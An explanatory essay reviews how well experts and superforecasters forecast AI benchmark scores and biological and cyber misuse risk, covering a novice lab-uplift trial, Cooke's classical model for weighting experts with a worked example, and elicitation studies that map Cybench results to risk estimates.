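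The participants also forecast when AI would reach each ability. The troubleshooting test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems with experiments. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the study's paper, reports that the median respondent thought AI would not match the top team on this test until after 2030. The Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

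The experts' risk estimates also imply that they thought an early match unlikely. The 1.5% estimate was for a scenario in which AI matched the virologists in a test at the start of 2026. Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk after such a match at 1.5% can give the match at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. These figures are group medians, so the limit is only approximate for any one expert.

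### Other forecasts of test scores

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts and superforecasters about the future of AI. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's answers from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

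The benchmark's operators change the problems regularly, and GPT-5.2's score is from the set for the third quarter of 2025, so models may do worse on later sets. The Institute nevertheless says that the question will resolve at 33% or more. A reader commented below the article that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. At the time of the survey, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The median forecast of the score was clearly too low, but there is weaker evidence that experts misjudged the models' underlying ability.

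A tournament that the Institute held in 2022 gives a longer record. It had 169 participants, and by 2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
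| Score on MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. But over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' usual caution may have helped them on slow-moving subjects and hurt them on AI.

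Individual participants in the tournament did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but still showed no advantage over extending the trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours such rules, so the result does not prove that a trend line beats a panel of experts on AI benchmarks. A developer can still extend the trend with little effort and compare that forecast with the panel's.

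Forecasters don't always underestimate AI capability. Epoch AI checked a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks, one of AI research and one of advanced mathematics, and fairly close on two others. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents explained their answers, and Epoch's reviewer suspected that they had based their forecasts on how hard the benchmark seemed rather than how quickly scores were rising.

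### The laboratory trial

High AI scores on virology tests are worrying mainly because they might mean that AI can help people do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete a set of tasks without human guidance. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

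The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that represent steps in producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Too few people succeeded in either group for the trial to show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through most of the intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

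The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts. The last column of this table is calculated from the others.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
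| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, and their medians lay between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Even the superforecasters' forecasts were too high. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than 1%.

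Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, which is true of their forecasts of the success rates. But the trial was meant to measure how much difference AI makes, and the virologists' medians imply the smallest relative increase, close to the later estimate of 1.3 for the core tasks. The virologists may have overestimated beginners because they have forgotten how hard the work is to learn, and may still have a reasonable idea of how little written advice helps. This may also be luck, since there were only 17 virologists and none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

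Three months after the original survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also expected 7% of beginners with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. No repeat seems to have been published yet.

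The original 0.3% is lower than the earlier study would suggest. By the time of this survey, o3 had already matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test, a result that the median expert in the earlier study had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two surveys are not strictly comparable because they used different samples and slightly different definitions of an outbreak. Still, the fivefold difference suggests that a test result may seem more alarming as a hypothetical than after a model has achieved it and no disaster has followed.

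### Test scores and practical effects

In these studies, experts tended to underestimate test scores but overestimated the practical effect of AI in the laboratory. One explanation is that they assumed users could easily draw on a model's knowledge. Hong and colleagues point out that specialists write biology benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a wrong answer. Members of the public had similar trouble in the British medical trial. In the laboratory, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

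Forecasters may also expect too much of interventions. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that people usually overestimate the effects measured in social science experiments. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but they removed 0.01 million. The programmers in METR's trial expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down.

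However, a single laboratory trial is weak evidence for a general rule. Its forecasters also overestimated how well the group without AI would do, so part of their error was underestimating how hard the tasks were, rather than overestimating how much AI would help. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and current ones may help beginners more.

If the pattern holds, the two errors will not cancel out. A company that relied on the experts in the 2025 study would have expected a model to take several more years to match the virologists, and would have had no safeguards ready when o3 did. It would then have overreacted if it took the match as proof that beginners could now do the work. It would have needed to ask separately when a model would match the virologists and whether beginners could then do the work.

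### Giving more weight to better forecasters

A forecaster is calibrated if events they consider 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Agreement among forecasters doesn't show that they are calibrated, because a group of virologists could all predict a 30% success rate and all be wrong.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method called the classical model that checks experts' calibration before relying on their forecasts. The experts first answer questions from their field whose answers the organiser knows but they do not. For each quantity they give three figures: one that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and one with a 95% chance of being too high. If an expert is well calibrated, about nine in ten true answers will fall between the outer two figures. The experts then answer the questions the organiser wants forecasts for, and the forecasts of those who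 did better on the first set get more weight. Scientists used the method for years to assess the danger from the volcano on Montserrat.

Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out two scores, one for statistical accuracy and one for information. The three figures divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and the shares that an expert actually gets s₁ to s₄. Over N questions, the mismatch is

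2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. If an expert's 90% range covers a fraction f of all plausible values, and both the range and the expert's median are centred on the middle of those values, the score is 0.9 ln(0.9/f) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − f)). An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

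Suppose that three experts answer ten questions about past benchmark results, with these invented outcomes:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bands | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0, 5, 5, 0 |
| Accuracy score | 0.68 | 0.014 | 0.55 |
| Width of 90% range, as share of plausible values | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| Information score | 1.15 | 2.38 | 0.37 |
| Final weight | 77% | 3% | 20% |

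Expert B is precise but overconfident, since half the true answers fall outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. Expert C is well calibrated but too vague to be much use. If the three experts expect a new model to score 40%, 80% and 30% on average, equal weights give a combined forecast of 50%, while the classical model gives 39%. The organiser can also set a minimum accuracy score, such as 0.05, which would remove Expert B.

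With only ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the true answer just 70% of the time would still get at least nine right about 15% of the time, and would then receive far too much weight.

Experts often do badly on such questions. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 uses of the model between 2006 and 2015 and found that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate. The weighted combinations were more accurate and more informative than equally weighted ones.

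This comparison tests the weights on the same questions used to set them. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, recounts how other researchers addressed this by splitting the known questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to test them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for the 33 studies. Performance weights had outperformed equal weights in 32 studies when the same questions were used for both purposes. On held-back questions they did so in 26, by a measure that multiplies accuracy by information. The performance-weighted forecasts were less accurate than the equally weighted ones on held-back questions, but scored higher because they were much narrower. Someone who mainly wants to avoid being surprised by a new model might therefore prefer equal weights. Cooke also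 invented the method that he and Colson were testing, and the held-back questions had known answers, whereas researchers can rarely check the forecasts they recruited the experts to make.

That last difficulty is especially serious for AI. An organiser could easily write calibration questions about benchmark scores, but the best forecasters of benchmarks may not be the best forecasters of harm. In the 2022 tournament, experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions, but superforecasters came closer to the success rates in the laboratory trial. Accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory results gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not very different from the 0.3% for everyone. Weighting forecasts by accuracy would have changed the risk estimate by much less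 than the spread among experts, where the middle half of estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%.

### From test scores to estimates of harm

Some researchers have asked experts to turn benchmark results directly into probabilities of harm. The procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) resembles one that the nuclear industry uses. Experts make estimates alone, discuss them, and then make new ones, which the researchers combine.

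*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used expert judgement to estimate risk from a model's results on the Cybench benchmark. The researchers told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating malware without AI. The experts then estimated the group's chance if it had a model that could solve a particular Cybench task but nothing harder. Seven experts completed the exercise, and the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding the question.

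For the hardest task, the experts' final estimates ranged from 38% to 75%, meaning they thought the model would add between 13 and 50 percentage points to the criminals' chances. The experts had discussed the tasks in two separate groups. Everyone in one group ended at 70% or 75%, while both remaining members of the other ended at 38%. The difficulty of the tasks impressed the first group, but the second thought that solving tidy puzzles had little to do with carrying out a real attack, which is messier.

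The experts disagreed about the evaluation gap, and another Cybench result could not have settled that disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring how much AI helps people with the real activity, as the laboratory trial did. Discussion within each group brought its members' views closer together but did not bring the groups closer, so a panel that meets together may look more certain than experts are.

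A larger attempt, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model estimates total harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker each year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. The researchers approached 43 experts, of whom nine agreed to take part and worked on one of the nine models. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. Because the model multiplies its inputs, two experts who differ by a factor of two on all four, always in the same direction, will differ by a factor of 16 in their estimates of total harm.

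The experts also differed in how they handled uncertainty. The researchers checked whether people gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. One participant estimated that a quantity would be a third of its starting value once attackers had AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value. Such checks can reveal carelessness, but they compare the experts with one another rather than with the truth. The combined estimate gave all the experts equal weight. For now, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and see the exercise mainly as a way to find out where experts disagree.

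Larger panels often disagree too. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disagreed most about how severe the most extreme outcomes would be. Experts can start from the history of cybercrime, but there is no past rate of catastrophes caused by misaligned AI. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict how fast AI would advance after various hypothetical results in tests of its ability to do AI research. METR notes that even when researchers can measure this ability, they disagree considerably about what the measurements imply.

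There are also very few suitable experts. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that useful estimates require people who understand both AI development and the field in which the harm would occur. Each expert in the cyberattack study had to make about 50 estimates twice for a single model. The researchers therefore also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and it sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable model. The imaginary experts' estimates also varied less than the real experts' did. Some workshop participants thought simulated experts were promising because they are cheap and always available, while others worried that little evidence supports them. Comparing them with human experts cannot resolve this,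 because nobody has yet checked the human estimates against real attacks. Researchers could instead give both groups questions like Cooke's, whose answers are known but too recent to be in the model's training data.
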